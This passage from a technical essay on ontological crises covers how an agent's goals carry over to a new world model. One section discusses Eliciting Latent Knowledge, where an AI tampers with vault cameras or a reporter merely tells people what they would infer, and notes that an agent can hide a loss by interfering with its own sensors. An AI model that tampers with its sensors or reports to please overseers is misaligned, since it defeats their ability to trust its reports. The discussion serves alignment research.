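The main argument for preserving only predictions is that an agent cannot check a difference that has no observable consequences. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example of the trouble such a difference can cause. An agent has two actions and only one possible observation. One action always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which and cannot find out from experience. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same way whether or not the monster exists.

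Kosoy proposes attaching rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state consists of the forecasts for every sequence of actions the agent might take, so two states with the same forecasts count as one. Any model of the agent's environment supplies these forecasts, and Kosoy notes that these rewards avoid de Blanc's problem because they are automatically defined in every ontology.

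This is less restrictive than defining utility over percepts, because the agent need not perceive the reward when it occurs. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maker that shapes scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to see what it has made, but doing so sets off the machinery and ruins the result. The agent therefore looks inside occasionally to test its methods and otherwise keeps the shutter closed, leaving its paperclips out of sight. She proves that for every reward function in her class there is some experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward in the state where the experiment began. (The class contains the continuous functions that value a mixture of states at the average of their values.)

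Her approach also supports forecast matching as a criterion for φ. In a finite state model, every reward function of this kind is a weighted sum of test outcomes. A map that satisfies forecast matching preserves each outcome, so it also preserves the sum. Several maps may satisfy this criterion, but they all give the new states the same utilities.

The four-cell corridor shows how a goal can be a test outcome. Consider the test "step left and see floor, then step right and see a wall". It always succeeds from cell 4 and never from the other three cells. Its outcome vector is therefore (0, 0, 0, 1), which is the utility function of an agent that wants to stand at the right end. The same test identifies the right end in the new model, so the agent doesn't need to be told which state that is.

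The argument doesn't apply if the old utility function gives different values to two states with identical forecasts. An empiricist may reply that such a utility function was a mistake, and many people would agree if the function depended on absolute rest in Newtonian mechanics. But in Kosoy's example, one action may still be better even though the agent can't learn which, and the person who wrote the rewards evidently thought that one was.

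Kosoy herself points to a goal that her definition doesn't seem to support. A bodyguard robot might have to destroy itself to save the person it protects. The result it aims for would then come after its last observation, when it could run no more tests. This goal is sensible for a bodyguard and hard to dismiss as a Flying Spaghetti Monster.

### The human simulator

The bodyguard loses all its observations. It is more troubling if the observations continue unchanged when the thing the agent was supposed to protect is gone.

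Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault containing a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after a series of actions, and another searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the cameras. Intuitively, the predictor "knows" about the tampering, since it could hardly predict the video correctly otherwise. The problem is to get it to honestly answer a question such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

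For their test case, they assume that both the predictor and the people use Bayes nets, networks in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A reporter that answers people's questions is then a map from the predictor's model (the new one) to the human model (the old one).

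The ELK report contrasts two such maps. The direct translator works out the human variables from the matching parts of the predictor's net, for example by finding which points in space contain the diamond. The human simulator ignores those parts. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, defines the human simulator in its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, as the map that translates the observations correctly and then infers everything else in the human net, as a person would from looking at the data.

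The two can differ when a camera is covered. Suppose the old model has only two states, diamond there and diamond gone, and the camera always shows which one is true. The new model adds the possibility that someone has covered the lens with a photograph of the diamond. In both models, the state stays the same whatever the agent does.

| New state | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
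|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, lens clear | diamond | there | there |
| Diamond gone, lens clear | empty pedestal | gone | gone |
| Diamond there, lens covered | diamond | there | there |
| Diamond gone, lens covered | diamond | gone | there |

The human simulator satisfies forecast matching exactly. The direct translator fails even observation matching, because it maps the last state, where the diamond has been stolen and a photograph of it is in front of the camera, to "gone". The old model then predicts an empty pedestal, but the camera shows a diamond. In this example, the criterion therefore rules out the direct translator, which is the right map, and leaves only the human simulator. If the old utility is 1 when the diamond is there and 0 when it is gone, the human simulator gives the last state a utility of 1. If guarding the diamond works nine times in ten and the photograph never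 fails, the agent will choose the photograph.

If the old model already has a state in which the diamond is gone and the lens is covered, the direct translator can map the new state to it and pass too, but the criterion still doesn't favor it over the human simulator. People do understand some kinds of tampering in the vault, but Christiano and colleagues worry that training on cases people understand won't determine which map the system learns, because both maps give the same answers in those cases. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake.

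Harder cases may not rule out every bad map. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a person to run the vault, try to fool other people, and then report what really happened. If there are a hundred software flaws to exploit, the operator may use one that the observers never thought of, and a reporter that copied the observers would miss it. A reporter that made better inferences with the same human net could check all hundred flaws and match the operator's labels, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands.

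More sensors and more actions would also help, because they allow more tests. If the agent could pull the photograph off the lens, the state with the stolen diamond would predict a diamond now and an empty pedestal afterwards. No state or mixture of states in the two-state model gives that prediction. The search for a map would fail, and the designers would at least learn that something was wrong. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to depend on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get around them all.

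One of the Alignment Research Center's worst cases is tampering that no later action reveals, because the cameras and machinery are connected to a simulation that convinces people instead of to the world. If the simulation were perfect, every test would have the same outcome as if the diamond were safely in the vault. The two situations would be the same instrumental state, so Kosoy's rewards would have to be the same for both, even though the diamond's owner would not value them equally. I think this decisively answers the empiricist argument, at least for an agent that can interfere with its own sensors. Such an agent's actions partly determine which differences are observable, so if it values only observable differences, it can stop a loss from counting by hiding it.

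Rejecting the human simulator doesn't supply a general definition of the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise way to specify the functions it should apply, or even to explain why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that each model corresponds to reality in some way that makes its predictions accurate, and that the direct translator should map the predictor's variables to reality and then to the human's variables. Like Yudkowsky's standard of tracking the same external facts, this describes the desired result well enough but gives the agent no test to apply. They can show that a training method fails without a general definition, because the right answer is obvious in examples like the vault, but choosing φ in less obvious cases requires one.

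### Different mechanisms behind one picture

The Alignment Research Center suspects that a solution will have to depend on the predictor's structure as well as its behaviour. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes one such approach, which is to find the normal explanation for a prediction and check whether it still applies in each new case. For example, a camera normally shows a diamond in frame after frame because light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but this explanation no longer holds.

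Paul Christiano then asked, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, whether such a check is always feasible. His closest thing to a counterexample comes from number theory. The Fermat test for whether a number n is prime picks a random smaller number a, computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n, and passes n if that remainder is a. Every prime passes, but so do the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

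A pass can therefore result from two different mechanisms. Someone who used the Fermat test as a definition of "prime" and searched for a number with some other rare property might end up with a Carmichael number. Similarly, a planner that searches for videos of a safe diamond might end up with a tampered camera.

Better tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers, and Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms were impossible to tell apart efficiently. He didn't find this very reassuring, because counterexamples are hard to look for without a precise definition of a distinct mechanism, and people had the Fermat test for many years before they found a reliable and efficient replacement. He thought there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.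 The Alignment Research Center's research has since moved towards a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling in understanding the outputs of neural networks.

If his doubt is justified, the correct φ might exist as a mathematical function but require more computation than any agent could perform. Even an efficient check wouldn't be a complete answer, because an unfamiliar mechanism isn't necessarily a bad one. For example, if a vault defeats a new kind of drill in a new way, it shows a diamond for an unusual reason, but the diamond is still there.

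### Verdicts on the three test cases

In the duplicate-state case, observation matching and forecast matching allow k to have any utility from 0 to 1, since all the states predict the same observation forever. Distribution matching can do better if the old model includes the agent's belief about which state it is in. Suppose the agent assigned probability 0.9 to g and 0.1 to h. A morphism has to link both to k, because no other state can receive their probability, and the resulting map gives k a utility of 0.9. The map leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged, which de Blanc's rule could not do, and splitting g into two states does not affect the result. But the 0.9 only reflects the agent's earlier uncertainty about a distinction it no longer believes in.

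The common-cause case has the same freedom in four places. Each state of model B specifies X1 and X2, and observation matching requires φ to preserve both, but the coin could have shown either side. Longer tests don't help, because the rounds are independent and the current coin has no effect on the next one. Distribution matching, with a relation that links worlds that agree on X1 and X2, gives a definite answer:

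| X1, X2 | Translated utility (probability that C = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.988 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 0.012 |

Someone who still believed in the coin would infer these probabilities from the two observations, so the map is a human simulator. It does less obvious harm here than in the vault, because model B has no hidden fact about a coin that could be inferred wrongly. Some latent variables, such as natural latents, leave less room for choice because the observations determine them more tightly.

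The criterion does best on the lamp itself. The agent can see the latch and the lamp, so observation matching requires the identity map, and a lit lamp keeps its full utility of 1 instead of the 0.70 it had under de Blanc's rule. For forecast matching, suppose again that the keeper model is the old one and the follower model the new one. From the state with latch 1 and lamp 0, the follower model predicts that the lamp will come back on, and no keeper state with the same observation gives that prediction. No map passes if forecasts must match in every state. If they must match only in states that occur, the identity passes, but the mismatched states could map to anything. Distribution matching misses this disagreement, because both models give the mismatched states a probability of zero. An agent that translated its utilities on this basis would have no reason to care whether forcing the lamp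 off kept it off for one step or permanently.

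## When agreement on predictions is enough to translate a hidden variable

Matching forecasts did not settle what the hidden coin should become in a model without one, but it does settle the translation of some other hidden variables. Suppose a gas has stood in a sealed tank long enough to settle. A rival theory might do without atoms, but if it predicts the same measurements and explains why the two ends of the tank agree, it must contain something that fixes the temperature. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a general version of this claim. The paper starts from Quine's point that models with the same predictions can differ completely inside, but it also gives some evidence that people's concepts do line up. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it.

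### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Both models contain two observable variables, X1 and X2, and Alice's model gives each combination of their values the same probability as Bob's does. Alice's model also has a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob's has Λᴮ, and these may be quite different. Alice wants to know whether Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, so that knowing the value of Λᴮ would be enough to work out the value of Λᴬ. In an ontological crisis, Alice has the old model and Bob has the new one, so the function she wants is a state map φ in the usual direction, from new to old.

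Wentworth and Lorell require each latent to mediate between X1 and X2, which means that X1 and X2 are independent given the latent's value:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ)

A mediator accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2. For example, the early rolls of a die with an unknown bias are evidence about its later rolls only because they are evidence about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the later rolls from the early ones.

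A latent Λ is redundant if each observable alone determines it, meaning that there are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a picture, to the extent that a viewer can tell it from any one small patch.

A natural latent is a mediator that is also redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. It is redundant because either of two well-separated chunks of the gas is enough to estimate it very precisely. It is also a mediator because the motion of the gas is chaotic, so once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the other.

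Both conditions can hold approximately, with errors measured in bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. It is zero if X determines Y, and 1 bit if Y is a fair coin flip independent of X. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). The mediation error is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to the distribution that would hold if Λ mediated perfectly.

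### A mediator determines every redundant variable

Suppose Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and another variable Λ′ is redundant over them. Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that Λ then determines Λ′. They explain that X1 and X2 both carry Λ′, and any information the two variables share has to pass through the mediator, so Λ′ must pass through it too.

In the exact case, an elementary proof shows that Λ′ is a function of Λ. Given any value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent because Λ mediates between them, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. They are also always equal, since both are Λ′. If Λ′ takes some value v with probability p given that value of Λ, then the probability that f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal v is p² because they are independent, and p because they are equal. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

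Every mediator therefore determines a natural latent. This makes a natural latent the smallest mediator, since any other variable that accounts for the correlation contains at least as much information. A natural latent also determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they differ only in how they label their values.

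### The translation theorem

Alice's guarantee follows. If Λᴬ is natural, then it is redundant. Λᴮ is a mediator by assumption, so Λᴮ determines Λᴬ, and Alice doesn't need to know anything else about Bob's model.

The converse also holds. If Alice's mediator Λᴬ is a function of each latent Bob could choose, it must be a natural latent. X1 is itself a mediator between X1 and X2, since X2 gives no further information about X1 once X1 is known. Bob may therefore choose X1 as his latent, so Λᴬ must be a function of X1. He may also choose X2, so Λᴬ must be a function of X2. A variable that is a function of each observable separately is redundant, and a redundant mediator is a natural latent.

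Therefore, if an old utility function depends only on a natural latent, it gives a definite utility to each value of the corresponding latent in any new model that meets the conditions. This avoids the choice of weights that de Blanc's rule required. His agent with a goal about temperature could keep that goal without a physicist's help if its quantum model made the same predictions about two parts of the region and accounted for the correlation between them.

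Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls natural latents "a first answer" to the question of whether an alien mind might have concepts that ours cannot express. Levine says the translation runs both ways, which is right when both latents are natural. Otherwise, only Alice's variable is guaranteed to have a translation, since Bob's may include detail that hers lacks.

### A thousand flips, twice

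Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of an approximate case. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X1 and X2, and the bias mediates between them exactly. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch will usually have the same median unless the coin is close to fair.

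According to their calculation, someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. A rough check gives a similar figure. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That covers about 6 per cent of the range, and the doubt there is about 1 bit. If the mediation error is ε_med and the redundancy error is ε_red, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediator, to

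ε_med + 2ε_red

In Carol's case this is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knew the bias could nearly always name the median.

Wentworth and Lorell leave halving this bound as an exercise. Given the bias, the first batch's median is independent of the second batch, so H(median | bias) equals H(median | bias, second batch). Conditioning on more variables never increases entropy, so H(median | bias) is at most H(median | second batch), which is 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits.

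The median is not a natural latent because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. They share about 3.9 bits of information, and the first batch's median accounts for less than one bit. Rounding the bias more finely would account for more, but the batches would then disagree more often about the rounded value. Wentworth and Lorell also argue that the bias of a die is an approximate natural latent between two sets of 500 rolls because both sets give nearly the same estimate of it. That example seems to face the same trade-off under their own entropy measure.

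### The coin in the common-cause case

In the common-cause case, the coin C in model A mediates perfectly, since X1 and X2 copy it independently. But it isn't redundant, because seeing X1 = 1 only raises the probability of C = 1 to 0.9, which leaves about 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. Seeing X2 = 1 as well would raise the probability to about 0.99, but averaged over the possible outcomes, the uncertainty after both observations is still 0.26 bits.

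The coin is therefore not natural, and model B is an example of how translation can fail. Model B has no coin, and X1 mediates instead, as in the proof of the converse. The approximate theorem barely helps here, because it limits the uncertainty about C to 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits, and the coin has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with.

No other variable in this case is natural either. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if X1 and X2 are independent given a deterministic constraint, which is a quantity that can be computed from either variable alone with the same result. In the common-cause case all four combinations of X1 and X2 occur, so the only such quantity is a constant, and X1 and X2 are still correlated given a constant. By the approximate measures, though, a constant is closer to natural than the coin is, with a redundancy error of zero and a mediation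 error of 0.32 bits.

Repeated readings would make the coin nearly natural. Suppose X1 and X2 were each a batch of nine readings of the same coin, and each reading was right with probability 0.9. Either batch alone would leave only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about C. Any other model that agreed on the batches' probabilities and explained their correlation would have to determine the coin to within about 0.01 bits, so a utility function defined on the coin could be translated into that model. Repeated readings would not help in the duplicate-state case, because no observation distinguishes g from h.

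### Testing the assumptions

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide their observations into X1 and X2, typically by place or time. This is easier for one agent that changes its mind than for two strangers, because de Blanc's agent keeps its sensors and can sort its observations by sensor or by date. The choice of division still matters. The coin is nearly natural if its 18 readings are split into the first nine and the last nine, but not if the first reading is separated from the other 17, because that one reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large chunks because their error bound grows with the number of observables. They would treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables of 500 rolls each.

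Mediation is a weaker condition than it looks, because Bob can always satisfy it by including X1 in his latent. The translation may then just read the old variable off an observation. An exact natural latent is always a function of X1 alone. So if X1 is a percept, a utility function over the natural latent is also a utility function over percepts, with the same faults as any other.

Suppose the vault has two cameras and that, in the old model, both always show whether the diamond is there. The diamond's presence is then an exact natural latent. In the new model, a thief can steal the diamond and cover both lenses with photographs of it. If both models give the same probabilities to what the cameras show, the theorem guarantees a map that sends the state with the covered lenses to "there". This map is the human simulator. A designer could avoid the problem by choosing observables that are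 not percepts, as in the gas example, where nobody measures the detailed state of a chunk. But both models would then have to contain those detailed states already, so part of the translation would have to be done before the theorem could be used for the rest.

The two models need to make the same predictions only about X1 and X2. This makes the theorem more useful in a real ontological crisis, because the old model can be wrong about the rest of the world.

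A small disagreement between the models about X1 and X2 does limited damage. Suppose Λᴬ has two possible values, and f1(X1) and f2(X2) always agree in the old model but have a 1 per cent chance of differing in the new one. If the agent uses f1(X1) as its definition of the old variable, the new model's mediator leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. But the agent has to choose between f1(X1) and f2(X2), and nothing in the old model favours either.

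The rarity of natural latents is a harder problem. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some pairs of observables have no natural latent, even an approximate one, and that the interesting examples are usually approximate. Things that last are one promising place to look. They consider a system whose state changes at random over a long period, where one component almost certainly stays the same while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The early and late states both reveal the lasting component and have almost nothing else in common, so that component is an approximate natural latent.

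### What a guaranteed translation leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but an agent may still be unable to find it. In a small finite model, the agent can easily find it by taking, for each value of Λᴮ, any value of X1 that can occur with it and applying f1. In a large model, even this could take too much computation, and the agent would first have to discover which of its old variables are natural, and over which parts of the world. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell say that agents that want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

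A translation that works now may also fail in new circumstances. In a dialogue on ontology identification, Daniel, a researcher in agent foundations, worries about this for natural latents in a neural network's activations. The activation of a single neuron doesn't include the information that gives it meaning, such as where the neuron sits in the network. Researchers have to reconstruct that information from samples, with no guarantee that the latent will stay the same for activations outside the sample. As a remedy, Daniel proposes a kind of world model in which every variable includes a description of how it relates to the others.

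The theorem doesn't cover interventions, because it deals only with the probabilities of X1 and X2 when nothing interferes. In the lamp case, the latch and the lamp always match, so their common value is an exact natural latent, and both the follower model and the keeper model determine it. The models still predict different outcomes after something forces the lamp off. Similarly, forcing X1 to 1 in the common-cause case would affect X2 in model B but not in model A.

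### Condensation

A world model contains many latents at different levels of detail, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem treats them one at a time. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from the 2025 manuscript *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, compares whole systems of latents. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) summarizes the theory as claiming, roughly, that there is a right answer to what concepts a set of data contains, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it.

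Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk has a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is for the clerk to fetch as little text as possible. A notebook on differential equations, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, avoids repeating the same material in two other notebooks.

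The questions stand for given variables, such as X1 and X2, and the notebooks stand for latents. The score for a set of questions is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to any of the answers, with each latent's entropy conditional on the latents above it. One latent is above another if it contributes to all the same variables and to others too. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. The condensation is perfect if the score equals that minimum for every set of questions.

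In two perfect condensations of the same variables, each latent, together with the latents above it, determines its counterpart in the other condensation. Perfection requires something like redundancy and mediation at every level. Any one of the variables a latent contributes to must be enough to determine it, and the broader latents must account for all the dependence among the narrower ones. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result, and that an approximate condensation supplies an approximate natural latent for any group of its variables, though sometimes only a weaker kind that takes all but one of the variables to determine.

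No condensation of the common-cause case is perfect. The table shows how far each of three systems exceeds the minimum cost, in bits.

| Latents | Asked for X1 | Asked for X2 | Asked for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin, plus separate noise for X1 and X2 (model A) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| X1, plus noise for X2 (model B) | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 separately, with nothing shared | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

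None of these systems is best for every question, so under this theory two agents have no reason to settle on the same one. The coin does particularly badly, because whatever mix of questions the agent expects, at least one of model B, its mirror image with X1 and X2 swapped, and the system with nothing shared will do better than model A.

Demski points out that some sets of variables have no perfect condensation, even approximately. The theory also ignores how much computation is needed, and he finds it artificial that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. It still needs a shared starting point, because dividing observations into given variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. He prefers to think of the given variables as questions the agent is interested in, which need not be about anything it observes directly.

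Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, gives an example where the way data is divided into given variables determines whether a concept appears at all. One version of the theory measures the length of actual strings of symbols instead of entropy. Recording a single coin flip takes a whole symbol, however biased the coin, so a latent for the bias saves no symbols. It can save symbols only if each given variable is a run of several flips. Demski calls this "an unfortunate blemish in the theory".

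*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) considers looser conditions under which a small set of latents in one system still determines each latent in the other, even if no two match exactly. One example is a random walk, in which a position moves up or down by one at each step. A model can describe the walk by giving the position at a time near the middle, then at a time within each half, and so on. Another model can do the same with different dividing times. Few of their latents will match, but a few positions in one model are enough for a fairly confident estimate of any position in the other. That may be all an agent with a utility function needs, because φ only has to compute the old variables from the new ones. Eisenstat doesn't yet know whether the same analysis extends to harder cases, such as the Ising model of a magnet near its critical temperature, where similar patterns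 appear at every scale.

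## Preserving dynamics

The dynamics-preserving criterion compares how two models' states change. Natural latents and condensation instead compare the probabilities of the models' variables, and they take time into account only if someone divides the variables by date.

In a deterministic model, a function gives the state that follows each state. This function is f₁ in the new model and f₀ in the old one. The agent can find what follows a new state s, described in the old model's terms, in two ways. It can translate s with the map φ and then take a step in the old model, which gives f₀(φ(s)), or take a step in the new model and then translate the result, which gives φ(f₁(s)). The map preserves dynamics if the two results are equal for every s. Mathematicians draw this as a square, with the models' steps running across and the map running down, and say that the square commutes. If it commutes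 for one step, it commutes for any number of steps, because each step starts from states that already correspond.

Suppose the new model is a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3. It maps onto an old model with two alternating states, even and odd. It does not map in the obvious way onto a deterministic old model with the states low (0 or 1) and high (2 or 3). The counter stays low after 0 but becomes high after 1, and in a deterministic model low can have only one successor.

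With chance and actions, transition matrices replace the functions, and the condition takes the matrix form already given:

φT₁ˣ = T₀ˣφ for every action x

Each side has one column for every new state, which holds the probabilities of the old states one step later.

### Which states can merge

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell studied a version of this condition for Markov chains, which have transition probabilities but no actions. They asked when merging a chain's states into blocks produces another Markov chain. They called a chain lumpable if states in the same block always have the same total probability of moving to any given block. The following chain is lumpable when a and b form one block and c another.

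| From | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

States a and b move between themselves in different ways, but each moves to c with probability 0.3. The square therefore commutes if the old model has a single state m in their place, where m moves to c with probability 0.3 and c moves to m with probability 0.4.

Now let b leave for c with probability 0.5 and stay put with probability 0.4. If we step and then translate, the chance of being in c is 0.3 from a and 0.5 from b. If we translate first, both states become m, which has only one exit probability, so no old model can match both. An exit probability of 0.4, for example, would be wrong for both states. No fixed number would be right, because the chance of leaving the block depends on how long the world has been in it. If the world starts in a, the chance of leaving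 is 0.3 on the first step. If it hasn't left by then, the chance on the second step is about 0.36, because it may have moved to b.

Bisimulation, the idea de Blanc borrowed, extends this to models with actions. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou gave the probabilistic version, and later work added rewards. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a way of sorting states into groups so that, for every action, any two states in a group earn the same reward and have the same total probability of moving into each group. If a deterministic φ satisfies the commuting condition and each new state has the same reward as its image, then grouping together the new states that share an image sorts them in this way.

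A negligible change in probability can break exact bisimulation. If b left for c with probability 0.301 instead of 0.3, a and b would no longer be bisimilar. Panangaden and colleagues describe a distance between states that avoids this problem. For each action, it adds the difference in immediate reward to γ times the distance between the two distributions over next states, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The largest of these totals is the distance between the states. The distance between two distributions is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the distance between the states it moves between. The definition refers to itself, but it has exactly one solution.

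Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in c and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. When b's exit probability is 0.301, a and b are about 0.002 apart. When it is 0.5, they are 0.30 apart, which here is exactly the difference between their long-run values of 4.24 and 4.54. But an agent that merged them and used a's transitions for both would value b at about 3.70, an error of 0.84. The error exceeds the distance because the mistake recurs at every later step in the merged model.

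### When the old plans still work

Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto turned the same idea into a map between two Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP homomorphism consists of a function f from the states of a detailed process to those of a simpler one and, for each detailed state s, a function gₛ that translates the actions available there. The map must preserve rewards, so taking action a in s gives the same reward as taking gₛ(a) in f(s). It must also preserve transitions, so the probability that gₛ(a) leads from f(s) to a given state of the simpler process equals the total probability that a leads from s to the detailed states that f maps to that state.

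A map that translates actions as well as states can merge more states. For example, folding the four-cell corridor in half turns cells 1 and 4 into "end" and cells 2 and 3 into "middle". The actions become "outwards" and "inwards", which mean left and right in the left half, and the reverse in the right half. The fold preserves the transitions, but it is a homomorphism only if both ends earn the same reward. It is not one if the agent is rewarded only for standing at the right end.

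Panangaden and colleagues collect three guarantees for homomorphisms. First, the best value the agent can achieve from a state and action equals the best value from their images in the simpler process. Second, a policy that is optimal in the simpler process remains optimal when carried back to the detailed one, where the agent chooses in each state any action that maps to the prescribed one. Third, every policy on the simpler process keeps its value when carried back this way. The proof for optimal values is by induction on the number of steps the agent looks ahead. If the agent considers only the immediate reward, the values are equal because the rewards are equal. If the values agree for an agent that looks m steps ahead, they agree for m + 1, because both processes give corresponding next states the same probabilities.

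In an ontological crisis, the new model has no rewards until the agent uses φ to define them. If the agent defines them as U∘φ, then φ preserves rewards by construction, and a deterministic φ that also satisfies the commuting condition is a homomorphism onto the old states it reaches. The agent can then keep the plans it made before the crisis, because the extra detail in the new model never changes which action is best for the translated goal. Agents that gave up the old model because it predicted badly most need this guarantee, but they will seldom find an exact map.

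Stochastic maps give a weaker guarantee. Any fixed sequence of actions has the same expected utility in both models, because the commuting square lets us move φ past each transition matrix in turn. But a plan that reacts to the state may have a different expected utility in each model. Suppose the old model has two states, with a prize behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the new model has one state, in which either door reveals the prize half the time. Mapping the new state to the two old ones with equal probability makes the square commute. An agent that sees the state can always win in the old model, but only half the time in the new one.

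### From dynamics to forecasts

Suppose φ preserves dynamics and also satisfies observation matching, A₀φ = A₁. Then both models give the same forecast of what the agent will see at any future time, whatever it does in between. For action x followed by action y,

A₁T₁ʸT₁ˣ = A₀φT₁ʸT₁ˣ = A₀T₀ʸφT₁ˣ = A₀T₀ʸT₀ˣφ

The first equality uses observation matching, and the other two use the commuting square. The left side contains the new model's forecasts from each new state, and the right side contains the old model's forecasts from the translated states. Longer action sequences require repeating the same step.

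A map can preserve predictions without preserving dynamics, and excluding such maps is the main thing that a dynamics requirement adds. Suppose the old model is the one from the duplicate-state case, with permanent states g and h, and the new model has two states that alternate. All four states look the same, so a map that sends one new state to g and the other to h matches every forecast. But the translated utility switches between 1 and 0 at each step, while in the old model it could never change. The commuting square rules this map out.

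The proof covers only forecasts for individual times. If the map is stochastic, forecasts for whole sequences may still differ. Suppose the new model has a single state that emits a fair coin flip at every step. The old model has two absorbing states, one that always emits heads and one that always emits tails, and φ sends the new state to an even mixture of them. Neither model's state ever changes, so the square commutes. Both models give heads a probability of 1/2 at every step, but the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 in the new model and 1/2 in the old.

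Observations are evidence about the old state, so seeing heads rules out the always-tails state in the old model. But the new state still translates to an even mixture. A deterministic map avoids this problem because it translates each new state to a single old state, so if it also matches observations, it preserves forecasts for sequences too. A stochastic map does the same if it mixes only old states that give every observation the same probability.

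De Blanc's two-way cost detects the problem with the coin-flip map. The two terms for simulating the new model with the old one are zero. The return map φ⁻¹ has to send both old states to the single new one, so the new model predicts fair flips for a state that always gives heads. This adds log 2 to the cost for each old state, or about 1.39 in total. The old transitions add another 1.39 for each action, as they do in the duplicate-state case. Forecasts match perfectly in that case, so only the observation term indicates the problem here. The rule would still choose this map because every other weighting has a higher cost, so the cost would only show that the fit is poor.

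Stochastic maps can also commute when the models' states are largely unrelated. One example uses the chain that failed to merge, in which a and b leave for c with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, and an old model with two states that each persist with probability 0.65 and otherwise swap. The map sends a to one old state, b to the other, and c to an even mixture of the two. The square commutes exactly, though the old model has nothing like c. If the agent could see when the world was in c, requiring observations to match would rule out this map.

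### Jenner's diagrams

So far we have taken the old model as given, but the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner uses the square to ask what makes any model good. In his essay *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, the top of the square is the world and the bottom is an agent's mental model of it. The map from the world to the model discards information, and the model is good if the agent can predict its own next mental state from its current one.

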